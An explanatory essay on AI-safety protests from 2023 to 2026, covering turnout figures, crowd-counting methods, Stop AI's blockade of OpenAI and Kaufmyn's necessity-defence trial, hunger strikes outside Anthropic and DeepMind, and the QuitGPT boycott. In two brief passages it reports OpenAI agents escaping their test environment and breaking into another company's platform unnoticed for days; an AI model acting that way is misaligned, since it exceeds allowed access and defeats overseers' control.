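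On 5 December, Pull the Plug led hundreds of people from the BBC's headquarters along Oxford Street towards Downing Street. LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) reported that more than 30 organisations took part, including Amnesty International UK and Extinction Rebellion. Anews reported that opponents of planned data centres came from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff. Some of them presumably came because of a local planning dispute and may have had no view on training frontier models.

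| Date | Place and target | Organiser | Turnout | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | London, Google DeepMind | PauseAI | 2 | Westminster Extra |
| Tue 23 May 2023 | Brussels, Microsoft | PauseAI | 5 | Volpicelli |
| Sat 21 Oct 2023 | San Francisco, with six other places | PauseAI | 30–40 in San Francisco | An attendee |
| Mon 12 Feb 2024 | San Francisco, OpenAI | PauseAI, No AGI | Dozens | VentureBeat |
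| Mon 13 May 2024 | London, science department, with protests in twelve other countries | PauseAI | About 20 in London | Wired, in Slashdot |
| Feb 2025 | London, Parliament Square | PauseAI | About 20 | Westminster Extra |
| Mon 30 June 2025 | London, Google DeepMind | PauseAI | A few dozen | Transformer |
| Sat 28 Feb 2026 | London, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug | About 300 at peak; 500 over the day | Transformer; Pull the Plug |
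| Sat 21 Mar 2026 | San Francisco, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 | Organiser |
| Sat 11 July 2026 | San Francisco, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Stop the AI Race | Over 200, or about 400 | San Francisco Chronicle; Financial Express |
| Thu 17 Sept 2026 | San Francisco, OpenAI, Anthropic and City Hall | Stop the AI Race | Dozens | Africanews |
| Tue 20 Oct 2026 | About 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | About two dozen at OpenAI; no national count | KQED |
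| Wed 11 Nov 2026 | New York, Google, with six other cities | Parents' groups | No count | — |
| Sat 14 Nov 2026 | San Francisco, OpenAI, with about 20 cities in all | Stop the AI Race | About 150 in San Francisco; about 100 in Paris | Agence France-Presse; organiser |
| Sat 21 Nov 2026 | London, Downing Street | PauseAI UK | About 1,000, or "hundreds" | TASS; Yeni Şafak |
| Sat 5 Dec 2026 | London, BBC to Downing Street | Pull the Plug | Hundreds | LaPresse |

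Between February and July 2026, the big marches went only to company offices. From September, most either ended at a seat of government or addressed their demands to a government. The targets changed because protesters had moved from demanding company promises to demanding laws and treaties. The head of PauseAI's French chapter told Agence France-Presse that the public could not trust companies to guarantee its safety. For PauseAI, the change was also a return to earlier practice, since the group had protested outside parliaments and summits from the start.

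### How people estimate a crowd

An observer can measure a small protest by counting heads, which is presumably how Volpicelli arrived at five. This works for a few hundred people if the observer has a high vantage point or a good photograph. A street-level photograph is much less useful because the people in front hide those behind, and people outside the frame are missing.

The usual way to estimate the size of a large, stationary crowd is to multiply its area by its density. Herbert Jacobs, who taught journalism at Berkeley, worked out this method in the 1960s while watching student protests from his office window. A loose crowd has about one person per square metre and a tight one has nearly two and a half. The area is easy to measure on a map, but the density is harder to estimate because people stand closer together near the stage than at the back.

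An observer can estimate the size of a march by standing at one point and counting how many people pass each minute. If 60 people pass per minute for five minutes, about 300 are marching. This misses anyone who joins after that point or leaves before reaching it, so careful counters use two points along the route.

Organisers often rely on sign-ups, which measure interest rather than attendance. The registration page for PauseAI's June 2025 protest showed 100 people as "going". Three days before the protest, Foot's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* reported that the group had told a local paper it expected more than 100. A few dozen came. Signing up takes only a click, and some of those who did so had probably never firmly decided to go. Other people turn up without registering, but in this case there were evidently too few of them to make up the difference.

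Estimates can also differ because observers count different things. Transformer's figure of 300 for the February march was the crowd at its peak, while Pull the Plug's 500 covered everyone who came at any time that day, including to the discussion afterwards. Organisers have a reason to prefer the higher total, but it is a reasonable measure of how many people a protest reached. It is misleading only when compared with another protest's peak.

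### Conflicting counts of the July march

Reports of a march's size can differ widely, as they did for the march in San Francisco on 11 July. The San Francisco Chronicle put the crowd at over 200, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. Financial Express gave about 400. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, a set of photographs for the local news site Mission Local, gave no figure more exact than "hundreds".

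"Over 200" is a minimum, so it does not strictly contradict 400, although few reporters would use those words for a crowd they thought was twice as large. Different assumptions about density could easily explain the rest of the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that the marchers filled a stretch of street 10 metres wide and 40 metres long, an area of 400 square metres. An observer who assumed one person per square metre would estimate 400 people, while one who allowed two square metres per person, because people walking with banners leave more room, would estimate 200.

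Turnover in the crowd could also explain the difference between the two newspapers' counts. In London in February, the total number of people who attended during the day was five-thirds of the peak. If the July march had the same ratio, a peak of 240 would have meant 400 people over the afternoon, and both newspapers would have been right.

The lower figure has somewhat better support because it came from a local newspaper that interviewed people at the march, while Financial Express gave no source for its figure. But this is only weak evidence that the local paper's count was more careful. The marchers crossed the Fourth Street bridge on their way from OpenAI to Anthropic, and one person with a clicker at the end of the bridge could have counted them. Without such a count, the best estimate is a range of 200 to 400, since a midpoint of 300 would imply more precision than the reports support.

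The uncertainty matters because organisers want to show that they are growing. The March figure of nearly 200 came from Trazzi's own post, and the July crowd could have been barely larger than the March one or twice its size.

### Claims to be the "largest ever"

Organisers have called at least five of these protests the largest, or one of the largest, in some category, and whether each claim is true depends mainly on which protests the category includes.

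The October 2023 protest was announced a day ahead as the largest AI safety protest to date, counting seven locations together. That forecast was probably correct, since earlier protests had been tiny. PauseAI called its June 2025 protest the "biggest protest yet", comparing it only with the group's own earlier protests. The claim is credible for a single site, because PauseAI UK's largest previous protest had drawn fewer than 50 people, but the thirteen-country protest of May 2024 may well have had more participants in total.

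PauseAI's press release called the February 2026 march the largest AI safety protest ever in its headline, and the largest "focused specifically on AI" in its text. *One year of PauseAI UK* later described it as the largest AI protest in the world. The claim about AI safety is the easiest to believe, since few other groups were organising such protests and the earlier ones were far smaller. But "AI safety" is an odd label for the march, because half the crowd came with a group that campaigns on present harms. The broader claims are harder to judge because artists, data-centre opponents and striking workers have also protested about AI, and PauseAI did not publish a comparison with those protests. Transformer, which had a reporter at the march, called it only the biggest in Britain.

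Trazzi announced the March event in San Francisco as "the biggest AI Safety protest in US History". The claim covers only the United States, so London's larger crowd three weeks earlier doesn't contradict it, and it is plausible because earlier American protests drew dozens. Trazzi's July march then drew a crowd that was larger or roughly the same size.

Pull the Plug was more cautious in December, claiming only that its march was one of the largest protests against AI so far. This is very likely true, since a few hundred people are still enough to rank near the top. The PauseAI UK march two weeks earlier was probably larger. The December event was called the "March Against the Machines", a name that a PauseAI sign-up page had also used for the joint march in February, so readers may confuse the two.

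### Is attendance doubling?

*One year of PauseAI UK* reports "(very) roughly exponential growth", with attendance doubling about every seven months. If a crowd grows from N₁ to N₂ in t months, its doubling time is t divided by log₂(N₂/N₁). Taking the June 2025 crowd as 50, the rise to 300 by February 2026 amounts to about 2.6 doublings in eight months, or one every three months. From February to the November march, the answer depends on whom one believes:

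- With TASS's 1,000, attendance doubled about every five months.
- With 500, which is one reading of "hundreds", it doubled about every twelve.

The seven-month estimate falls between these, so the London figures are consistent with it. But three or four rough counts are not enough to distinguish steady exponential growth from a single jump in early 2026.

Some of that jump has other explanations. The June 2025 protest took place on a Monday evening and the February march on a Saturday. PauseAI also had a partner in February that brought half the crowd. Every protest at a frontier lab with a reported count above 100 fell on a Saturday. Technology protests can still draw large crowds on weekdays. Hundreds of people rallied on a Thursday in autumn 2026 outside the London headquarters of Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to a Guardian report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull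 the plug*. But Palantir has military contracts and many opponents who have little interest in frontier AI.

San Francisco does not fit the pattern. Stop the AI Race drew nearly 200 people there in March, 200 to 400 in July and about 150 in November, all on Saturdays. The November crowd may have been smaller because the group was organising in some 20 cities at once, though supporters elsewhere could hardly have travelled to San Francisco in large numbers anyway.

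Growth seems to depend heavily on the news. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sign-ups reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. These are the group's own figures, and volunteering online is easier than marching. Still, they support PauseAI UK's view that AI progress itself attracts the most recruits, and they suggest that attendance may rise in bursts and fall back in quiet months.

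### The 3.5% rule

Activists often cite the political scientist Erica Chenoweth on how many people a movement needs to succeed. With Maria Stephan, Chenoweth assembled data on 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and later observed that none had failed when at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at the peak. Extinction Rebellion did much to popularise the figure in Britain.

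Britain has about 69 million people, so 3.5% is about 2.4 million. Even if TASS's count for the November march was right, the march would have to be roughly 2,400 times larger, which is a little over eleven doublings. At one doubling every seven months, PauseAI UK would reach 2.4 million in the middle of 2033, but very few things keep doubling for that long.

But the comparison is little help in judging whether these protests can succeed. The campaigns Chenoweth studied were trying to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or secede. They often won because soldiers, police and officials stopped obeying orders, which is more likely when their own relatives are in the crowd. A lab does not depend on the obedience of the police. The closest equivalent would be its research staff refusing to cooperate, and the share of the British population that protests is a poor guide to what a few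 thousand engineers, mostly in California, would do.

It is also unclear which population the 3.5% should be measured against. The marchers in London want American companies to stop and the US and Chinese governments to sign a treaty. In the United States alone, 3.5% would be about 12 million people.

Even for revolutions, 3.5% is only a rule of thumb. Chenoweth has since identified two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain after 2011, where campaigns passed the threshold and failed. Many other campaigns succeeded with far fewer people. A huge crowd may also partly be a sign that a government is already losing control, in which case the same number of marchers would achieve less against a secure government.

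The more modest demands could be met with very little turnout. A company may publish an overdue safety report because a few journalists and politicians have embarrassed it. Passing a law takes a majority of legislators, but some of them may respond to a few dozen persistent constituents. So it would be wrong to conclude from a march of 300 people that the protest failed, or from a march of 1,000 that a pause is getting closer.

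PauseAI UK hopes to draw very large crowds eventually. In one of its scenarios, an AI catastrophe that falls short of extinction brings a million people to Westminster, and the prime minister feels obliged to open negotiations for a global pause. This is possible, but a march of that size would not guarantee a change in policy. On 15 February 2003, a huge crowd marched through London against war with Iraq. Police estimated 750,000 people and the organisers two million. Britain still joined the invasion the next month.

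## Blockades, trials and hunger strikes

Even a march of a million people may not change a policy, and some campaigners have concluded that the number of protesters matters less than how much each one is willing to sacrifice. A few have chained the doors of a lab, and one of them has gone to jail for it. Others have gone on hunger strike outside a lab's offices.

Chaining a door is civil disobedience, the kind of open law-breaking that divided Stop AI from PauseAI in 2024. Lawful marchers seek attention, while people who block a door also try to disrupt the company's work and take on legal risk. A hunger strike on a public pavement breaks no law and doesn't directly disrupt the company, and the physical harm falls on the striker.

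David Krueger, the founder of Evitable, has suggested that Wynd Kaufmyn, the activist who went to jail, could one day be remembered as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*. Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, played down the comparison because her sentence was so short. The cases also differ because Parks disobeyed the segregation rules she opposed, whereas Kaufmyn and her fellow Stop AI activists do not object to trespass law and broke it only to protest against OpenAI. They could not defend themselves by attacking the law, so they had to argue that an emergency excused them from obeying it.

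### The blockades of OpenAI

Stop AI planned its court case before its first arrest. According to *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post by one of its organisers, activists would sit down at the gate of OpenAI's Florida Street office on 21 October 2024, accept arrest, and return after each release until a court kept them in custody. They would then plead the necessity defence, which excuses an offence committed to prevent a greater and imminent harm. The organiser hoped that winning would bring "legal freedom to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances". This was too optimistic, because one jury's verdict does not bind the next and the activists would have had to prove necessity again after every blockade.

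Stop AI members were already facing charges over the 2024 protests when they went to OpenAI's offices on Third Street on Saturday 22 February 2025. Stop AI (2025) had advertised a "legal protest" there from 2 to 4 pm in memory of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The listing said that someone had killed Balaji, although the county's medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide. According to Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*, the group also announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting down in front of the doors. Some people who signed up for the lawful rally may not have expected a sit-in at the same place.

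Sam Kirchner, one of the group's founders, announced through a bullhorn that they would lock the doors. His co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, claimed a "right of necessity", ran a steel chain through the front door handles and locked it, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Reichstadter, Kaufmyn and others then sat down in front of the door.

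OpenAI called 911. According to the prosecutors' account of the evidence in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, officers told the protesters they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and the police issued citations and cut the chain from the door. Fox LA reported three arrests, which is compatible with the citations because Californian police often arrest people for minor offences and release them with a citation.

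The February blockade took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed, according to KQED. Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, wrote that the activists were trying to stop employees from going to work. Few employees can have been going to work that day, though the description may fit the earlier blockades. The February blockade probably did not delay OpenAI's research at all, and this became a weakness in court.

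### Three defendants and one trial

Reichstadter, Kirchner and Kaufmyn faced trial. They readily admitted blocking OpenAI's doors and told reporters they were going to court to raise awareness. Stop AI predicted that for the first time in history "a jury of normal people" would consider the threat of extinction from AI.

The defence wanted Sam Altman as a witness. In November 2025 an investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, served Altman with a subpoena on stage during a conversation with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Futurism's *Legal Trouble* reported that Stop AI claimed responsibility, but Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* reported that the office said its investigators had already tried several times to serve the document at OpenAI's headquarters and through its online portal.

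Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw the subpoena out. Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge, and the court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue it when the trial opened. It is unclear how much Altman's testimony would have helped the defence. They could already show that he took the danger seriously, because he had said publicly that the worst outcome of AI could be "lights out for all of us". His testimony could not have shown that blockading OpenAI's headquarters would reduce that danger.

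By then Kaufmyn's co-defendants had dropped out of the case. Kirchner missed a hearing on 21 November 2025, and Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. He had split from the group and has been missing since. After an earlier arrest, a judge had ordered Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI's premises. He announced on X that he would keep protesting against the company, and police arrested him outside its headquarters on 4 December, the day before the trial was due to start. He was still in the county jail without bond the next day. The court moved the trial to 29 January, but it did not open until June.

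Reichstadter was free again by May 2026, when he camped on top of a Washington bridge for five days to protest AI and the war in Iran, as AP's *Protester comes down from atop Washington bridge* reported. He was charged with obstruction, unlawful entry and failing to obey an officer, according to WHMI, a Michigan radio station. In June he stood beside Kaufmyn on the steps of San Francisco's City Hall on the morning her trial began. Gazetteer SF described her as the first member of the group to stand trial in the city, so no jury there had yet tried Reichstadter. It is unclear whether prosecutors dropped, settled or only postponed the San Francisco charges against him.

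The jury found Kaufmyn guilty of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. "Riot" is the wording of the offence; prosecutors described a sit-in. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news service, reported the same four. But her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the business-interference charge "because of first amendment issues", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. If she is right, three convictions stand. News reports in August still listed the charge, probably because they relied on the district attorney's press release, which came out before the sentencing.

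Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days. Begert sentenced her to 14 days, but she had to serve only seven because each day in custody counted as two. She could work off her fines with 128 hours of community service, and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, an order that Mishaan planned to challenge. Courts have punished similar protests more severely. The defendants in *People v. Weber* (1984), a California Court of Appeal case, had demonstrated against nuclear weapons at a San Diego submarine base and the arms manufacturer General Dynamics. They received between 12 days and nearly six months in custody.

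She reported to jail on Friday 14 August. She told Democracy Now! by telephone from jail, in *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, that AI systems "may kill all of us", and blamed the technology for surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. Several outlets called her the first person jailed for protesting against AI. It would be more accurate to call her the first to serve a sentence for it, because Reichstadter had already been held in the same jail awaiting trial.

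The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". Khan (2026) condemned the sentence on behalf of a human rights group in *AI Safety Protester Jailed* and called for peaceful protest to be protected. Both Jenkins and Khan seem to overstate their case. A chained door could trap someone inside during a fire, but prosecutors did not report that the protest had put anyone in danger. And Kaufmyn went to jail for refusing to leave a doorway, after the police had offered the activists a place a few feet away where she could have expressed the same opinions.

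Activists have continued to use such tactics since her conviction. Khan reported that more than 30 student activists occupied a Washington building that houses an OpenAI lobbying office, and that police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. Stop AI itself is now appealing to San Francisco's legislators. Kaufmyn told a crowd of about 20 outside City Hall that "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

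### Whether AI risk can excuse a blockade

In California, a defendant who pleads necessity has to prove six things, which Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the standard instruction to juries, sets out. In Kaufmyn's case they were that:

1. she acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
2. she had no adequate legal alternative;
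3. her actions did not create a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid;
4. she actually believed that what she did was necessary to prevent the harm;
5. a reasonable person in her position would have believed so too;
6. she had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

She had to show that each of these six elements was more likely than not, a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Failing to prove any one of them would defeat the defence. Her own belief was probably the easiest to establish, since she was willing to go to jail for it. She also had not helped to create the emergency, since she had taught at City College of San Francisco for four decades and did not work for a lab.

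**Imminence.** Kaufmyn did not have to prove that extinction was more likely than not. Most people would call it an emergency if a building had a one-in-five chance of collapsing within the hour. Stop AI's members often cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 20%, so the size of the risk may not have been the main difficulty.

It was harder to show that the danger was immediate. In November 2025 Kaufmyn told reporters that she saw a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years". The judges in *People v. Weber* wrote that necessity "is not a cause or a potentiality" and requires an immediate fear. The missiles those defendants protested already existed and could have killed millions of people within an hour, while the superintelligence Kaufmyn feared did not yet exist. On this point her case looks weaker than theirs, which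 had already failed.

Her best reply would be that the last chance to prevent a disaster can come long before the disaster. If a bomb is set to go off in two years but nobody can reach it after tomorrow, the emergency is today. I think few people would dispute this in principle.

But the defence would also have had to show that February 2025 was close to such a deadline. Reichstadter has said that "no one knows how close that edge is", and the organiser who announced the first blockade had written that AGI within a year "makes no sense".

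The group also planned to rely on harms that were already happening, such as disinformation and deepfakes. These harms are immediate, but padlocking an office door does little to stop them.

Future defendants may have better evidence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed against the labs in November, describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July and broke into another company's platform. OpenAI did not notice for days. This evidence could not help Kaufmyn, because the jury convicted her the month before the escape and had to consider what she faced in February 2025.

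The police had pointed out a legal alternative to her. In *People v. Weber*, the judges thought the defendants' option of protesting lawfully was also enough to defeat their defence. A defendant can answer that there was no time to turn to the authorities or that doing so "would be futile", wording quoted in the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Pettway*. Stop AI could argue that legal routes were futile because open letters and years of lobbying had not slowed the labs, but that reasoning would let anyone who lost a political argument break the law.

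The November lawsuit makes this harder for the next group of activists, because prosecutors could cite it as a lawful way to seek the same result. If judges dismiss such cases without considering the danger, activists could argue somewhat more plausibly that lawful alternatives are futile, although they could still go to Congress or the state legislature.

Federal courts in the western states use the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, which requires defendants to have reasonably expected their conduct to prevent the harm. California's instruction does not state this requirement separately, but a reasonable person would be unlikely to think an act necessary if it had no prospect of working. Locking a closed office for part of a Saturday is unlikely to meet either test, and Stop AI's organiser had hoped only to be "a thorn in OpenAI's side".

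Nobody can tell whether a blockade lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion or raises it by as much, for instance by making other campaigners look unreasonable. This weakens an argument that a defendant might make, that a one-in-a-billion reduction justifies trespass because, with about eight billion people alive, it would save eight lives on average. The same reasoning would also excuse much worse crimes. The judges in *People v. Weber* had a similar worry, and wrote that accepting the defence would let hungry people pillage markets. Many demonstrators who obstruct abortion clinics are just as sure that they are saving lives, but California's courts also deny them the defence because they interfere with someone else's constitutional right.

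**Proportion** was the strongest part of Kaufmyn's case. Chaining a door does trivial harm compared with human extinction, and the police soon removed the chain. The argument would be harder to make for blocking a data centre, which Stop AI has also talked of doing, if hospitals or emergency services depended on its computers.

The remaining question is what a reasonable person would have believed. The defence called the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that companies should have to give rigorous safety guarantees before developing more capable AI. His evidence could well have convinced a juror that Kaufmyn's fear was reasonable. But the jury also had to decide whether a reasonable person would have thought the blockade necessary, and many people who share her fear don't think it was. PauseAI's members, for example, are about as worried as Stop AI's, but their group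 forbids law-breaking.

### Whether the jury considered necessity

A judge has to put the necessity defence to the jury only if the defendant offers substantial evidence for it, meaning enough for a reasonable jury to find necessity more likely than not. When the trial opened, Begert had not decided whether to allow it. Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days with the defence and less without it.

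The judge probably let the jury hear the necessity argument. IBTimes UK reported that Kaufmyn argued necessity and that the jury rejected it, and the Israeli news site ynet also reported that jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. Russell's appearance also suggests this, because his views on AI would have had little bearing on whether Kaufmyn sat in front of a door. But courts can admit expert evidence for other reasons. Weeks earlier, Russell had testified about AI's dangers in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, where the judge had told lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

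Neither news report describes Begert's instructions, so it is less certain that he formally told jurors they could acquit Kaufmyn on this ground. Such an instruction may not have made much difference. *People v. Weber* covered two trials, and both juries convicted, although the judge allowed the defence in one and refused it in the other.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

While awaiting trial over the blockades, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 1 September 2025. He took water, vitamins and electrolytes but no calories. In 2022, he had fasted for 14 days to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency.

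The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* lists three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. On the first day, Reichstadter gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting and said he would fast until he got one. The meeting would have taken Amodei about an hour, whereas stopping AI development would have ended Anthropic's main business.

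Amodei did not reply, and the company had made no public response two weeks into the fast. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he later told Gazetteer SF, his "body was beginning to shut down".

Michaël Trazzi started a second hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office on 5 September, in support of Reichstadter but with a much narrower demand. He asked Demis Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so, according to the announcement reproduced in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025). Trazzi later marched for the same conditional pause with Stop the AI Race. He told Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, that he had looked for something that would make the world better and that Hassabis might agree to within a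 couple of weeks.

Denys Sheremet, who had dropped out of a master's degree in AI, travelled from Amsterdam to join Trazzi's fast. Sheremet said Hassabis himself had warned that everyone might die because of the technology DeepMind was developing, and he wanted Hassabis to act accordingly. Hassabis had signed a 2023 statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The San Francisco Standard reported that the two men began together, but Waite, who interviewed them both on the fourth day, wrote that Sheremet joined on the third. Waite's version is probably right, since the Standard also described Sheremet as six days into his fast when Trazzi would have been on his eighth.

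Trazzi fainted, and on Thursday 11 September he announced that he was stopping on the advice of two doctors. He counted 9 September as day five, which made 11 September day seven, though only about six full days had passed. Sheremet was still fasting that Saturday, when he and Reichstadter compared their experiences by video call and Reichstadter advised him on what to take.

DeepMind's staff paid more attention than its management. Several researchers stopped to talk, as did some from Meta's nearby offices, though many others walked past looking at the floor. Trazzi wrote that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on the open letter. Hassabis did not respond publicly about a pause until January 2026, long after the fast ended.

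### Sincerity or coercion

A hunger strike could influence a lab by convincing people that the striker's fear is real, or by making executives feel that they will be to blame if the striker comes to harm.

Onlookers can be fairly sure that Reichstadter believes what he says, because someone who only wanted publicity would presumably find an easier way to get it than going without food for 30 days. But his sincerity doesn't necessarily mean they should worry more about AI, since people also make great sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

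Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an onlooker thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is as dangerous as the strikers believe. Suppose also that the chance of at least one person going on hunger strike over it is 90% if AI is that dangerous and 60% if it isn't, since many people sincerely hold alarming beliefs. On seeing a hunger strike, the onlooker should raise the estimate slightly, from 10% to about 14% (0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.54)).

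An onlooker can learn more from Trazzi's fast than from Reichstadter's. Trazzi spent three years working in AI, mainly on safety research, and knows the arguments on both sides. Reichstadter has also taken drastic action over the climate, abortion and war, so he seems to need less provocation than most people.

Hassabis and Amodei had much less to learn from the strikers, because both had signed the 2023 statement and so already accepted that AI might cause human extinction. Their employees were a more promising audience. An employee who had stopped thinking about the danger might start again after passing a hunger striker on the way to work every morning. Reichstadter said he wanted to see whether Anthropic had "10 people of integrity", comparing the company to the biblical city of Sodom, which God agreed to spare if ten righteous people could be found there.

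A hunger striker probably has to rely on shame or guilt to move an executive who already accepts the risk, which is why strikers can be accused of coercion. A striker who says "meet me or I will go on starving" is making a threat, even though he threatens only himself. If companies gave in, people with other causes would have a reason to try the same thing, including people who want faster AI development. An executive could therefore sympathise with a striker and still think it best never to make concessions to one.

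The strikers can reasonably answer that executives who do something they already think right are not giving in to a threat. Trazzi chose his demand with that in mind. Reichstadter's demand that Anthropic stop its work is harder to defend this way. But Amodei could have offered to meet him if he ate first, which would have given later strikers little encouragement.

A fast is also more coercive when the striker is willing to go further. Trazzi stopped when doctors told him to. A company that expects a striker to stop before he is in serious danger can wait, so the London fast was a weak threat, which also makes it easier to justify. Reichstadter's fast was a stronger threat because he had promised to continue indefinitely, but Anthropic waited and he stopped too.

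Stop AI's first blockade had already led people in the AI safety community to argue about whether drastic protest makes campaigners more or less believable, and much of that argument also applies to hunger strikes. In the press release announcing the blockade on the Effective Altruism Forum, the group put the probability that AGI would cause extinction above 99%. One commenter warned that readers would check this, find that only a fringe of experts agreed, and dismiss the activists as cranks, whereas climate protesters can at least point to a wealth of scientific work. Someone else replied that climate science does not give much support to fears of human extinction either, and that this had not held back Extinction Rebellion. The organiser broadly accepted the criticism of the press release but defended the figure as a long-term estimate.

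Each commenter may be right about a different audience. Ordinary passers-by seldom look up expert surveys, so an exaggerated figure may do little harm with them. But the people walking past the hunger strikers were researchers at Anthropic and DeepMind, who know the surveys well. Trazzi's demand suited these researchers better, because they could agree with it without accepting any particular estimate of the risk.

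Hunger strikes also endanger the strikers. Remmelt thought they might become a trend, and urged anyone considering one to take vitamins and electrolytes. In San Francisco, a 71-year-old supporter, Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, said she might begin her own. People who expect everyone to die within a few years may not take enough care of their health, and a movement that admires fasting could attract people who are in no state to judge the risk. Organisers don't have to encourage hunger strikes, even though adults have a right to choose them.

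Strikers could avoid many of these problems by announcing that they will fast for a fixed period, say a week, under medical supervision. They would still show that they were serious, and since no concession could end the fast early, nobody could fairly accuse them of blackmail. They would probably get less attention, because people follow an open-ended hunger strike partly to find out how it will end.

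## Boycotts by customers and protest by employees

Customers can withhold money from an AI lab and employees can withhold scarce labour, whereas a hunger striker can make executives uncomfortable but can't take away anything they need to run the company.

Customers can boycott a company by organising a refusal to buy from it until it changes its conduct. Employees can walk out together for a few hours, or strike, staying away until they win a concession or give up. They can also resign and publicly explain why.

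A boycott needs far more participants than a staff protest because one customer matters much less to a lab than one researcher, especially if a rival hires the researcher. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $20 a month, and Platformer put OpenAI's revenue at $25 billion a year by the end of February 2026, so each cancellation costs the company about one hundred-millionth of its income. But a boycott is easier to join, because a customer can switch to a similar chatbot in a minute, while a researcher who resigns may give up a large salary and shares.

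### How QuitGPT began

The QuitGPT boycott started in late January 2026, a month before the Pentagon deal that made it famous. Public records had shown that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. Organisers also objected that ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, was screening job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relayed a report by MIT Technology Review. They took their strategy from a video by the marketing professor Scott Galloway, who argued that losing subscribers could hurt the stock market and that a falling market might sway Trump.

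This gave OpenAI little reason to negotiate, because the campaign's real target was Trump. The campaign was also small. By mid-February about 17,000 people had pledged to cancel or said they already had, though TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* called that number difficult to verify. Even if all of them had been paying subscribers, OpenAI would have lost about $4 million a year, or 0.02% of its revenue. The sociologist Dana Fisher told MIT Technology Review that a small wave of cancellations rarely sways a company, though a large one can.

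### The Pentagon contract

In late February the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to let the military use its model Claude without restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting those restrictions. The same day, Anthropic lost its contract and OpenAI agreed to deploy its own models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

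OpenAI published the main terms on Saturday in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The military could use the models for "all lawful purposes", but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics saw a gap in this because American agencies can lawfully buy location records, browsing histories and financial data from commercial brokers, and information that anyone can buy may not count as private. An AI model could combine such records into detailed accounts of millions of people's lives.

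Users reacted that weekend. On Saturday, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as on Friday, and one-star reviews rose nearly ninefold, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower in Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026). Claude reached the top of the American app chart, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

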